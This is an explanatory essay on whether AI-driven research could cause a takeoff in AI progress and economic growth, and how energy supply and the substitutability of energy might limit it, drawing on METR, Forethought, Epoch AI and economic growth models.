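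METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining research at Anthropic. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. METR stressed that this number was very uncertain.

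If 80% of the increase came from AI, AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Davidson's formula gives this speedup if AI had automated between 17% and 42% of research tasks, assuming that progress is proportional to research output. But Anthropic's researchers mostly used AI as an assistant, so it is hard to say what share of tasks it had automated.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, citing commercial confidentiality. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period.

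A more direct test had less impressive results. METR (2026) studied a contest to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. It estimated that each further 1% improvement cost roughly $2,500 in human labour. METR spent more than $10,000 on preliminary runs with AI agents, but the agents contributed little.

These results are compatible, because an assistant can speed up people's work without being able to make discoveries alone. Neither result shows that progress will keep accelerating, since a useful tool could double the speed of progress just once.

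### Three feedback loops

Davidson's model combines software, hardware and investment. Forethought separates the process into three loops, which makes it easier to see where energy enters.

In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, training data and how people use a finished model. Energy hardly matters here, since the same chips can run better software on the same power supply. Forethought estimates that this loop alone could produce about four improvements as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

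In the chip technology loop, AI does the research now done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs chips, and ASML, which makes the machines that print them. The energy this loop uses depends on how efficient the chips are. Performance per dollar has been growing 1.49-fold a year and performance per joule only 1.34-fold, so a fixed budget buys chips that draw about 11% more power each year. Counting operations can miss part of the improvement in computing. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

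In the chip production loop, robots build and run chip factories, along with the mines and supply chains that support them. Energy is a main input for both making and running the chips. This loop is essentially Binder's self-reproducing industry with computers as one of its products, so the same payback times and construction delays apply.

Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, then chip research, and then chip production. Software research happens entirely on computers, and AI companies can generate the necessary training data themselves. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on knowledge that specialists pass on to their apprentices. Chip production also requires advanced robots, which have been slow to improve.

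The order matters because the software loop might finish before the others begin. Forethought describes three scenarios that it finds fairly plausible:

- **Gradual.** Software and chip research are not enough for acceleration. Progress starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024 and speeds up only as AI and robots build more chips.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves about a thousandfold and then slows down. A second acceleration comes later, from better chips and more of them.
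- **Rapid.** Software improves a millionfold or more within months. The resulting AI then finds ways to build chips and factories much faster, so the physical loops start quickly too.

A lack of power would hold back the gradual scenario from the start. In the rapid scenario, AI would become far more capable before it needed a larger power supply, and AI that capable might be able to build something like Binder's fast solar grid. The software loop therefore largely determines whether energy limits takeoff itself or only what happens afterwards.

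Forethought thinks effective compute could conceivably double every day or so at the fastest, about 100 times as fast as in recent years. For software, it reasons that developers can test some improvements to a finished model within a day. Once those improvements ran out, the pace would depend on how long it takes to train a new model, which is now about three months. For chip production, it again relies mainly on how fast fruit flies reproduce, which is weak evidence about chip factories.

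### When a compute trend becomes an energy model

Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of leading AI supercomputers doubled every year between 2019 and 2025. The largest AI data centre is now Colossus 2 in Memphis, which draws about 0.95 gigawatts. World electricity use averages about 3.2 terawatts, as estimated earlier from data centres' share of it. That is about 3,400 times as much, or 11.7 doublings, so if the largest site's power kept doubling every year, it would match the world's current electricity use in about 12 years. A 10% error in the world total would move that date by less than two months.

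The trend would have to end sooner, because AI runs on many sites. If the total computing power of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year and their energy efficiency grows 1.34-fold, their power use grows about 1.9-fold a year. Starting from roughly 200 terawatt-hours in 2026, AI would use a tenth of today's world electricity after about four years and all of it after about eight.

Construction time already matters. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, so for the largest site to keep doubling every year, a company has to start building one more than four times as large as the current largest. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have about 2.5 times the computing capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028, which is close to the old trend.

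As long as AI uses less than 1% of the world's electricity, it can grow by taking power from other users, so a forecaster can extend the compute trend without modelling power stations. Once AI uses a large share, its power use can grow only about as fast as the total supply. For AI's power use to keep doubling every year, the supply would have to grow at a continuous rate of 0.69 a year. Binder's maximum rate for an automated economy that runs on present solar technology is 0.48. With today's energy mix, the maximum is 1.15, but only while fossil fuels last.

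If electricity grew at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year (about 1.6-fold) and chips kept getting 1.34 times more efficient each year, physical compute would grow about 2.2-fold a year. If electricity grew by only 2% a year, close to the recent growth in world energy use, physical compute would grow about 1.4-fold. With sixfold annual gains from algorithms, effective compute would still grow about eightfold a year. But if most of those gains require ever larger training runs, a power shortage would slow algorithmic progress as well as the growth of physical compute.

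## Accounts based on economic growth theory

Compute-based accounts leave open how much an economy would produce with the extra computation, and how much of that output would go back into chips, power and research. Economists approach both questions through a production function. A common one is the Cobb-Douglas function:

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is the level of technology. The exponents roughly match the shares of income that go to capital and to workers. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 26%, because the same workers have to run twice as many machines. With a fixed workforce and fixed technology, growth therefore slows, and it stops when all investment goes into replacing worn-out equipment.

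Lasting growth in output per worker has to come from A. In semi-endogenous growth models, which descend from a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, research produces A:

growth rate of A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

R is research effort and θ is a constant. As in Tadepalli's model, λ measures how well research effort adds up and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive, a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower growth. Steady growth requires research effort to keep rising, and A then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. If λ/β is 0.5, for example, a research workforce that grows by 4% a year supports technological growth of 2% a year. These models are called semi-endogenous because growth ultimately depends on the growth of the population that supplies the researchers.

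### When capital can do the work of labour

Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001) presents an early economic model of advanced AI in which the one changed assumption is that computers can do human jobs. At first, computers do only the few jobs where they have the greatest advantage, and they make the remaining workers more productive, so wages rise. Eventually they do most jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as computer prices. Growth rates rise by a factor of ten or more, even though Hanson sets the pace of technological progress outside the model.

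A small example shows why. Suppose each worker uses $300,000 of capital and produces $100,000 a year, and companies can now buy a machine that does everything a worker does. To get the most output from the Cobb-Douglas function, they put a third of their money into ordinary capital and two thirds into machine workers. Twice as much investment then buys twice as much of both, so output doubles. The diminishing returns to capital have disappeared, and the economy grows exponentially at a rate that depends on what a machine worker costs:

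| Price of a machine worker | Annual output per dollar of capital | Growth rate if a quarter of output is reinvested |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $0.08 | 0.02 a year |
| $100,000 | $0.37 | 0.09 a year |
| $10,000 | $1.70 | 0.43 a year |

The calculation ignores wear. Binder's costs for robots and computing come to about $11,000 per worker replaced, close to the value in the bottom row. Full reinvestment at that price would give a growth rate of about 1.6 a year. This is twice his figure of 0.79, partly because the Cobb-Douglas function assumes robots can replace furnaces and buildings more easily than they can in real factories.

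Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review many models of this kind and find that the result is robust.

So far growth is fast but steady. It can become explosive once some of the output also pays for automated research. If A now stands for output per unit of capital and s for the share of output reinvested, the simplest version has two equations:

growth rate of K = sA

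growth rate of A = θ × (AK)^λ × A^(−β)

If A were constant, capital would grow exponentially. But a rise in A makes capital grow faster, and the extra output funds more research, which raises A again. These equations lead to a finite-time singularity for any positive λ, and diminishing returns to research only delay it, however quickly ideas get harder to find. Full automation puts the production loop exactly on the borderline between slowing and accelerating growth (p = 1 in the growth law), so even weak feedback from research makes growth accelerate.

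This borderline result holds only if machines can make every input, because a fixed input such as land brings the production loop back below 1. Whether better technology can make up for a fixed input then depends on the returns to research and the elasticity of substitution.

### Automation task by task

Real automation is partial, so many economists divide work into tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, takes this approach. Cunningham and colleagues regard the paper as the foundation of the economic literature on self-improving AI. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, the tasks that only people can do limit total output, however cheap the others become.

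Growth then depends on how fast the human share of tasks shrinks. In the extreme case of zero elasticity, suppose machines are unlimited and a fixed workforce starts out doing half of all tasks. If that share halves every ten years, output doubles every ten years, which is fast by historical standards but not explosive. If the share instead falls by five percentage points a year, output doubles after five years and is ten times its starting level after nine. In the tenth year the last human task disappears, and only the supply of machines limits output.

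Both economies look similar for the first few years, so evidence that human tasks are a bottleneck today is little help in predicting whether they would prevent an explosion, unless it also shows that the last tasks would be hard to automate.

### The long historical record

Before machines could think, output produced more workers more slowly, by feeding a larger population. More people had more ideas, which raised output again. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, David Roodman tested whether history fits this pattern by fitting a growth law with random shocks to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. He estimated the exponent p at about 1.55, which means each doubling of output raised the growth rate by about 46%. His median date for the singularity was 2047.

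Recent growth is too slow for that date. By the formula from the first section, a law with a p of 1.55 that reaches infinity 28 years after 2019 requires a growth rate of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The world economy was growing at about 3%, which would put the singularity about 60 years after 2019, even if the law still held.

Roodman's curve probably stopped holding for the same reason that von Foerster's population curve did. As people grew richer they had fewer children, so output no longer turned into more researchers at the old rate. AI could restore this link, since companies can buy machine researchers with output. The curve is some evidence that feedback between output and researchers can accelerate growth for a long time, but it cannot show that AI would restore that feedback.

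The data are also weak. No one recorded world output in 5000 BC, so the early figures rest largely on population estimates and the assumption that most people lived near subsistence. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel argued that the figures are too unreliable to establish a smooth acceleration. The record could equally reflect a few separate jumps, such as the Industrial Revolution, each with its own causes. If so, there is no curve to extrapolate, though the record still shows that growth rates can change greatly.

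### A network of research sectors

Progress in one field helps research in others, an effect that a single research equation leaves out. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips let programmers run more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress and automation in each sector make research in other sectors more productive. In the model, higher output also finances more research in every sector, and growth becomes explosive if these technological and economic feedback loops together outweigh the effect of ideas getting harder to find.

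Whether growth is explosive depends on a table of elasticities. Each entry gives the percentage by which progress in one sector speeds up when the level of technology in the same sector or another rises by 1%. Growth is explosive if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a single number that measures the combined strength of all the feedback loops, is above 1.

In a hypothetical economy with two sectors, a 1% rise in the level of software speeds up software progress by 0.7% and hardware progress by 0.4%, while a 1% rise in hardware speeds up hardware progress by 0.7% and software progress by 0.4%. Without spillovers, growth in each sector would slow, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both levels rise by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 0.7% + 0.4% = 1.1%, so growth accelerates. This total of 1.1 is the dominant eigenvalue of the matrix of effects. If the spillovers were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the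 eigenvalue would be 0.9 and growth would fade. An estimate based on software alone can therefore miss an explosion that depends on spillovers.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* based its rough odds for the software, chip technology and chip production loops on then-unpublished mathematical work by Halperin and Houlden. The odds are judgments about how strong each loop is, and the mathematics only shows how to combine them.

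Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. If AI fully automates software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. This result holds even with bottlenecks between tasks, provided that automation of the remaining tasks advances fast enough.

The six-year timeline comes mostly from the current pace of AI progress and does not require strong feedback. If software efficiency already triples every year (g = 1.1), the single-equation growth law reaches a singularity in six years with a p of only 1.15. With the same p, an economy growing at 3% a year would take more than two centuries.

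Ord's objection that economic models leave out generation time applies here. With a p of 1.15 and a singularity in year six, software would be doubling every three months by about the middle of year four, having improved roughly 300-fold. Companies now take about three months to train a new model. Beyond that point in year four, each new model would have to bring a larger gain than the last, or training would have to get faster. The simulation is therefore better evidence for a gain of hundreds of times within a few years than for what would happen in year six.

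### Acceleration without an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish two outcomes that people often confuse. In a self-sustaining acceleration, AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, training compute or other outside inputs. In an intelligence explosion, capability becomes infinite at a definite date.

An acceleration can be temporary. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's computation to zero, overall efficiency would only double. Progress would speed up and then stall until AI learned to improve the other process. Other gains have a fixed limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can improve by at most a factor of two.

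Their core feedback loop runs from better algorithms to more capable AI and back to better algorithms. It is self-sustaining if:

return to research × research gain per unit of capability × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the terms as follows:

- **Return to research: about 1.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the inputs to research. This is a version of r.
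- **Capability gain from better algorithms: about 6.5.** A tenfold rise in effective compute adds about 15 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index.
- **Research gain per unit of capability: nearly unknown.** For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

They then compare this threshold with what AI companies report. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that it made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold.

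The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from the staff's own estimates. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean only 2% to 4% per point. Labour is also just one input to research, so even a real fourfold gain for engineers would raise total research output less than fourfold.

However, the threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table shows the threshold under different estimates, with growth in research inputs held at threefold a year.

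| Annual gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 18% |
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 6-fold | 9.4% |
| 10-fold | 7.3% |

Ho and colleagues' central estimate, based on their capability scores, is sixfold, which makes the threshold almost equal to the 9% estimate. The highest figure that Cunningham and colleagues list is tenfold, and at that rate the loop would already be self-sustaining if staff estimates were right. The loop is still too weak at every rate in the table only if AI's help is closer to what METR's survey found.

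An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If the fourfold gain consisted of one doubling over the first 12 points and another over the last four, the return over the last four would be 17%. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They suggest that companies publish how much of their research budget goes to staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research, since outsiders can only guess at these shares.

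### Adding money to the loop

The calibration holds investment fixed, although more capable AI earns money that buys more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their theory but leave measuring it to future work. They expect it to be slower than the software loop.

The growth rates already given allow a rough estimate of this loop's strength for a single AI company. Revenue at AI companies has grown about threefold a year and the top index score by 14 points a year, so each point has come with about 8% more revenue. If compute rises in proportion to revenue, the loop's strength is 0.08 × 6.5, or about 0.5. The core loop has a strength of 0.56 if AI makes researchers four times as productive, and 0.28 if it makes them twice as productive. In the theory, the strengths of the two loops add up, so the total is about 1.1 with the fourfold gain and 0.8 with the twofold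 gain. More revenue would also pay for more experiments, which would raise both totals.

On these numbers, AI companies could be near the threshold even though the software loop alone is not. But revenue has grown partly because more customers adopted existing products, so 8% overstates what capability alone brings in. Most of the money that AI companies spend also comes from investors rather than customers. Above all, the calculation assumes that a company can buy more chips and power without pushing up their prices, which is reasonable for one small company but not for the whole industry.

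Faster AI progress might also do little for the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which help produce other goods and services. The core loop requires improvement only in the narrow kind. AI could therefore advance quickly in programming and mathematics but slowly in work whose results are harder to check, and the acceleration would barely show in GDP.

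### GATE and the choice to invest

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a simulation that joins a compute-based model to a growth model, adds most in its treatment of prices. In its AI development module, investment buys chips and research. The resulting effective compute determines what share of tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" can do them. A macroeconomic module then calculates output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

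Davidson's compute-centric model assumes that investment surges once AI becomes useful. In GATE, a planner instead sets investment by weighing consumption today against consumption later. In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly, so investment responds immediately to future gains that real investors might doubt. An optional setting adds uncertainty, which is likely to reduce investment and slow automation.

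GATE models compute the way companies buy it. A single Nvidia H100 chip costs about $30,000 and performs about 10^15 operations a second, so a dollar buys roughly 10^18 operations a year. At that price, $1 billion would buy 10^27 operations a year, about twice what xAI used to train Grok 4. But large clusters also need buildings, cooling, networks and electricity. When companies across the economy try to expand at once, suppliers run short of capacity and each extra chip costs more. GATE represents this with adjustment costs that grow faster than investment.

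Better software makes every chip more productive, including those already installed, while better hardware helps only when companies buy new chips. Research on both follows the semi-endogenous equation above, with physical limits on how efficient they can become.

Companies can also substitute extra computation when a model is in use for some of its training. In GATE's example, allowing a model trained with 10^30 operations 100 times as much computation per task makes it as capable as a model trained with 10^31. This substitution stops working after a few orders of magnitude, so a sufficiently hard task still requires a larger training run.

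GATE leaves out research unrelated to AI, new kinds of work, and differences between manual and cognitive tasks. The last omission matters for takeoff because robots may take longer to develop than software. GATE also reduces all algorithmic progress to one number, so it cannot represent gains that appear only in large training runs. It is most useful for testing how one assumption affects the rest of the model, such as how long adjustment costs delay growth.

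### The case for modest growth

Daron Acemoglu reached a very different result in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. For small changes, the gain is approximately the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving in those tasks. His figures were:

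1. AI could affect about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value.
2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI in 23% of those within ten years, a share he took from a study of computer vision. This leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI would save about 27% of labour costs in these tasks. Labour makes up a little over half of total costs, so the total saving is about 14.4%.

Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thought even this might be too high because the studies behind the 27% covered tasks that are easy to learn, so he lowered the estimate to 0.53% to allow for harder ones.

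*AI and Growth: Where Do We Stand?* (2024), by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, uses Daron Acemoglu's method but draws different input values from published studies. Its median estimate is that AI would add 0.68 percentage points to annual productivity growth, about ten times Acemoglu's estimate, with a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points. Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about how many tasks companies would find it profitable to automate, which depends on the price and ability of AI systems that did not yet exist.

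Evidence from companies gives some support to both sides. In a survey of over 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three, or nearly 0.5% a year. That is much closer to Aghion and Bunel's median than to Acemoglu's estimate, though the survey measures productivity differently from Acemoglu.

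Neither estimate can show whether a takeoff is possible, because the method leaves out feedback loops such as machines that build machines and AI that does research. Acemoglu expected both to matter little within ten years. If AI did every task in the economy for free, the formula would give a one-time gain of about 53%, which is labour's share of costs, and growth would then return to normal. Acemoglu's argument is strongest as a warning that useful AI can spread slowly and save little at first.

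William Nordhaus tested for signs of an approaching takeoff in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth accelerates without limit if companies can easily substitute information technology for other inputs. This acceleration should show up in economic statistics as faster productivity growth, a rising share of income going to capital and a rising share of information technology in the capital stock, among other signs. Most of the tests were negative. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock were rising, but too slowly to suggest a singularity for many decades.

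His data predate today's AI systems, so the tests measure how well older computers could replace other inputs. People who expect a takeoff predict that AI will change how well computers can do this. The tests are still worth repeating because they should eventually detect an economy-wide explosion, though they might miss a software intelligence explosion.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu reviewed the wider set of objections in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They considered growth ten times faster than today's plausible if AI could broadly replace human labour, but thought high confidence was unwarranted. They left several questions open, including those about physical bottlenecks in production.

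### Where energy enters

Most of these models have no separate input for energy. The table shows where it appears and how much its absence matters.

| Model | Where energy appears | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Within capital | Growth can exceed what the energy payback time allows |
| Trammell and Korinek, self-replicating machines | Within capital | The same |
| Roodman | Not in the main fit, which has only output | No warning of a physical limit |
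| Davidson and colleagues | In neither feedback loop | Little while software drives growth, more once hardware and output do |
| Cunningham and colleagues | As a possible limit on future compute | Little for the core loop, which holds compute fixed |
| *GATE* | In limits on computation, and optionally in a fixed input | Limits the level of growth more directly than its speed |
| Acemoglu | Nowhere | Almost none for gains this small |
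| Nordhaus | Within other inputs | Statistics could miss a shortage of power that had not yet begun |

Treating power stations as ordinary capital in a model means assuming that investors can expand them as fast as everything else and at a constant cost. In the example of the $10,000 machine worker, the economy grows at 0.43 a year if a quarter of output is reinvested, just below the 0.48 that Binder calculates as the maximum for an all-solar economy. If half is reinvested, the formula gives 0.85, which present solar technology could not support, but nothing in the production function would show this.

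Software models seem safer, because better algorithms can run on the same power supply. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if training compute keeps up:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If a power shortage held T at 100, capability would rise with A until A also reached 100, then stay at 10,000 however much the algorithms improved. This example is an illustration, not an estimate. Past algorithms may have worked best at large scale only because companies expected to keep buying more compute, and researchers with a fixed supply might look for different algorithms.

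## Whether intelligence can replace energy and materials

A shortage of power would hold output down permanently only if nothing else could substitute for energy. The three kinds of model differ most sharply on this point. Binder's basic calculation assumes an elasticity of substitution of zero, meaning that each industry needs its inputs in fixed proportions. Half the electricity then makes half the steel, and better engineering can't change that. The identity behind effective compute has an elasticity of 1 because it is a product, so doubling algorithmic efficiency makes up for halving the power. The Cobb-Douglas function, common in growth models, also has an elasticity of 1.

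### Unlimited intelligence on a fixed energy supply

Suppose energy makes up 5% of an economy's costs, and the elasticity of substitution between energy and everything else is 0.5. The standard constant-elasticity formula then becomes:

Y = 1 / (0.95/A + 0.05/E)

Y is output, E is energy, and A stands for all other inputs, including intelligence. Each is a multiple of its present level, so today all three equal 1. In a competitive market, energy's share of costs is 0.05 × Y/E. Here is what happens if A grows and energy stays at 1:

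| A | Output | Energy's share of costs | Price of energy (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% | 48 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% | 282 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% | 385 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% | 400 |

The first tenfold rise in A raises output almost sevenfold, but raising A from 1,000 to infinity adds only 2%. Once A is very large, output is 20 × E, so it grows as fast as the energy supply. Output would grow 2% a year if energy grew at its recent pace, or at a continuous rate of 0.48 a year at the maximum Binder calculates for an all-solar economy.

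For any elasticity (σ) below 1, the ceiling with a 5% energy share is 20^(σ/(1−σ)) times present output.

There is no ceiling if the elasticity is 1 or higher. At an elasticity of 2, the formula is:

Y = (0.95√A + 0.05√E)²

With energy fixed, a 100-fold rise in A now raises output 91-fold and cuts energy's share of costs to 0.5%. A 1,000-fold rise in A raises output about 900-fold, and output has no upper limit as A grows. But the same formula gives 90% of today's output when E is zero, and no real economy could run without energy. An elasticity above 1 is therefore at best an approximation over a limited range.

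### The argument from cost shares

Hulten's theorem gives economists a good reason to think that an input with a small cost share has a small effect on output. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) explains that in a perfectly competitive economy, if oil producers become 1% less efficient, total output falls by 1% multiplied by oil sales as a share of the economy. For small shocks, nothing else about the supply chain matters. Companies buy energy until the last unit is worth only what it costs, so losing a small amount reduces output only slightly.

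According to the rule, losing 10% of the energy supply would reduce output by 0.5%, close to the 0.55% given by the formula with an elasticity of 0.5. For a 90% loss, however, the rule gives a 4.5% reduction and the formula gives 31%.

The difference arises because an input's share of GDP changes. Baqaee reports that world oil sales rose from 2% of GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980, after a series of supply shocks. The same shock would have done almost four times as much damage in 1980 as in 1972.

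AI could make energy scarce even if the energy supply doesn't shrink, because everything else would grow. In the economy where A has risen 100-fold, losing 10% of the energy supply would reduce output by 8.5%. Energy's share is 5% today, when machines and skilled people are scarce. When they are 100 times as abundant, the share could be 84% or 0.5%, depending on the elasticity, and we can't determine which from today's share.

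### The ecological economists

Ecological economists think standard models get the elasticity wrong for physical reasons. Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen set out this position in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971). Production turns concentrated energy and ordered materials into goods, waste heat and scrap. Workers and machines carry out this transformation but are not its raw materials. A better saw wastes less wood, for example, but making a table still takes wood. He criticised growth models by Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz in which increasing capital makes up for an ever smaller flow of resources, because building the capital also takes resources.

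He also argued that materials scatter irreversibly, so complete recycling is impossible even with plenty of energy. Critics have mostly rejected this, because thermodynamics allows scattered atoms to be collected and purified with enough energy. For example, copper can be extracted from ordinary rock, but this takes far more energy than extracting it from ore. A shortage of materials is therefore often a shortage of energy, although a particular metal can still be hard to replace in the short run.

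The saw argument establishes a minimum amount of wood per table, but not per dollar of output, because people may pay more for a better-designed table made from the same amount of wood.

Robert Ayres and Benjamin Warr tried to measure energy's contribution to growth in *Accounting for Growth* (2005). They counted useful work, which is the energy an economy uses multiplied by the efficiency with which its engines, furnaces and motors convert it. With useful work added to capital and labour, their model closely reproduced American growth from 1900 to the mid-1970s without the large unexplained technology term that standard models need. In their fit, useful work matters far more than energy's share of costs implies. If that is right, Hulten's theorem understates energy's importance even for small changes.

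The evidence that useful work drives growth is weaker than the model's close fit suggests. Output, capital and useful work all rose together for most of a century, so the fit cannot show which one drove the others. Growth could also raise useful work, since richer people buy more heating and transport. Useful work also includes conversion efficiency, so it already contains much of the technological progress that the model is supposed to do without.

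Herrmann-Pillath (2025), in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth*, applies similar reasoning to AI. He argues that real computers cannot reach even Landauer's limit, that more efficient computers will lead people to use more computation in total, and that faster innovation will use up more materials because products will become obsolete sooner. He concludes that AI cannot cause explosive growth.

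The argument about efficiency shows only that demand for power will grow if cheaper computation leads people to use more energy. If the power supply is fixed, total use cannot rise, so the energy saved in one place goes into producing something else, which raises output. Present hardware could also become several orders of magnitude more efficient before reaching Landauer's limit.

### Murphy's argument against endless decoupling

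In Garrett's model, GDP depends on energy use continuing to rise. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) argues against endless growth without assuming such a tight link. He starts from the fact that energy use cannot grow forever. If it grew 2.3% a year, or tenfold a century, it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth in a little over 400 years, and waste heat would become a problem before then. Once energy use levels off, economic growth has to come from efficiency or from activities that need few physical resources, such as counselling or trading art.

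Murphy supposes that half the economy is non-physical when physical growth stops. If the economy keeps growing tenfold each century, the physical half shrinks to 5% of the total after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food, energy and materials would then cost people almost nothing. Murphy finds this absurd for necessities in limited supply, since one person could afford to buy them all and raise the price. He concludes that their price must settle at some finite level and that growth must then stop. For example, if the non-physical part could never exceed 75% of the economy, total output could only double after physical growth ended.

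The argument about prices does not show that a fixed energy supply limits growth. Suppose the supply is fixed and people always spend 5% of their income on energy. When incomes double, the price of energy doubles too, so nobody can buy up the supply cheaply, but people still have twice as much of everything else. A minimum share of spending limits growth only if the price of energy stays constant relative to other goods, and the price of a scarce necessity would rise.

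Replacing energy with intelligence depends on whether people can keep getting more value from each unit of energy. Murphy (2011), in *Can Economic Growth Last?*, examines how much more efficient the main uses of energy could become. Heat engines, including power stations and cars, account for about two thirds of American energy use, and he doubts that their efficiency could even double. Many electric motors are already around 90% efficient, and the best LED lamps at the time were within a factor of three of the maximum possible efficiency for white light. He expects a twofold improvement overall, and says that even a fourfold one would only delay the end of growth.

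In the fixed-energy calculation, doubling the efficiency of all energy use raises the ceiling from 20 to 40 times present output, and quadrupling efficiency raises it to 80 times. That growth would be large by historical standards but a small fraction of what some takeoff models predict.

These estimates mostly concern machines that do the same task with less energy. People can also save energy by changing the task. Murphy accepts that online banking and better computers have done this, but he points out that ships still have to push through water and cooking still has to heat food. His limits are convincing for moving and heating things, but much less so for computation, which has far more room to improve.

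Growth in services could also get around limits on energy and materials. GDP measures what people are willing to pay for, and a better medicine or film may take no more energy to produce than a worse one. Murphy agrees that some activities can grow almost independently of energy, but doubts that they could make up 99% of the economy and then 99.9%. He concedes that this argument follows less directly from physics than the limit on energy does. It depends on what people would want once they had enough physical goods.

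Growth in the value of services would raise GDP even if no new factories were built. It therefore supports accounts of economic growth much more than accounts of an industrial explosion, which is growth in physical industry.

### Measuring substitution for energy

The elasticity is hard to infer from total output, because a 10% cut in energy lowers output by 0.55% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 0.51% if it is 2. The effect on prices differs much more, since the same cut raises the price of energy relative to other inputs by 23% in the first case and 5% in the second. Economists therefore estimate the elasticity from how input prices and quantities move together.

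*Directed technical change as a response to natural-resource scarcity* (Hassler, Krusell and Olovsson, 2019) uses American data on fossil fuels from 1949 to 2009. When the price rose, spending on fuel as a share of output rose almost in proportion, so companies must have kept using nearly the same amount. The paper gives two estimates of the annual elasticity, 0.005 and 0.054. A company cannot quickly replace its boilers and lorries, so within a year it mostly has to pay the higher price.

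Substitution is easier over longer periods. *Measuring Energy-saving Technological Change* (Inoue, Taniguchi and Yamada, 2020) examines five-year changes in 12 rich countries, and its preferred estimate is 0.41. *Capital-Energy Substitution and Shifts in Factor Demand* (Koetse, de Groot and Florax, 2006) combines 156 estimates from 21 studies of how far capital can replace energy. Its baseline is 0.26 for studies that follow one place over time, 0.51 for studies that follow several places, and 0.83 for comparisons between places at one moment. These comparisons probably reflect long-run differences in equipment.

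The ceiling is extremely sensitive to these differences. The last column uses the same 5% energy share and fixed supply as before:

| Evidence | Elasticity | Maximum output (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Hassler and colleagues, annual | 0.005 to 0.054 | 1.02 to 1.2 |
| Koetse and colleagues, over time | 0.26 | 2.9 |
| Inoue and colleagues, five-year changes | 0.41 | 8 |
| Koetse and colleagues, several places over time | 0.51 | 23 |
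| Koetse and colleagues, between places | 0.83 | over 2 million |

The estimates from Koetse and colleagues cover only substitution between capital and energy, so applying them to the whole economy gives a rough illustration. The margin of error on the highest estimate also extends above 1, where there is no ceiling.

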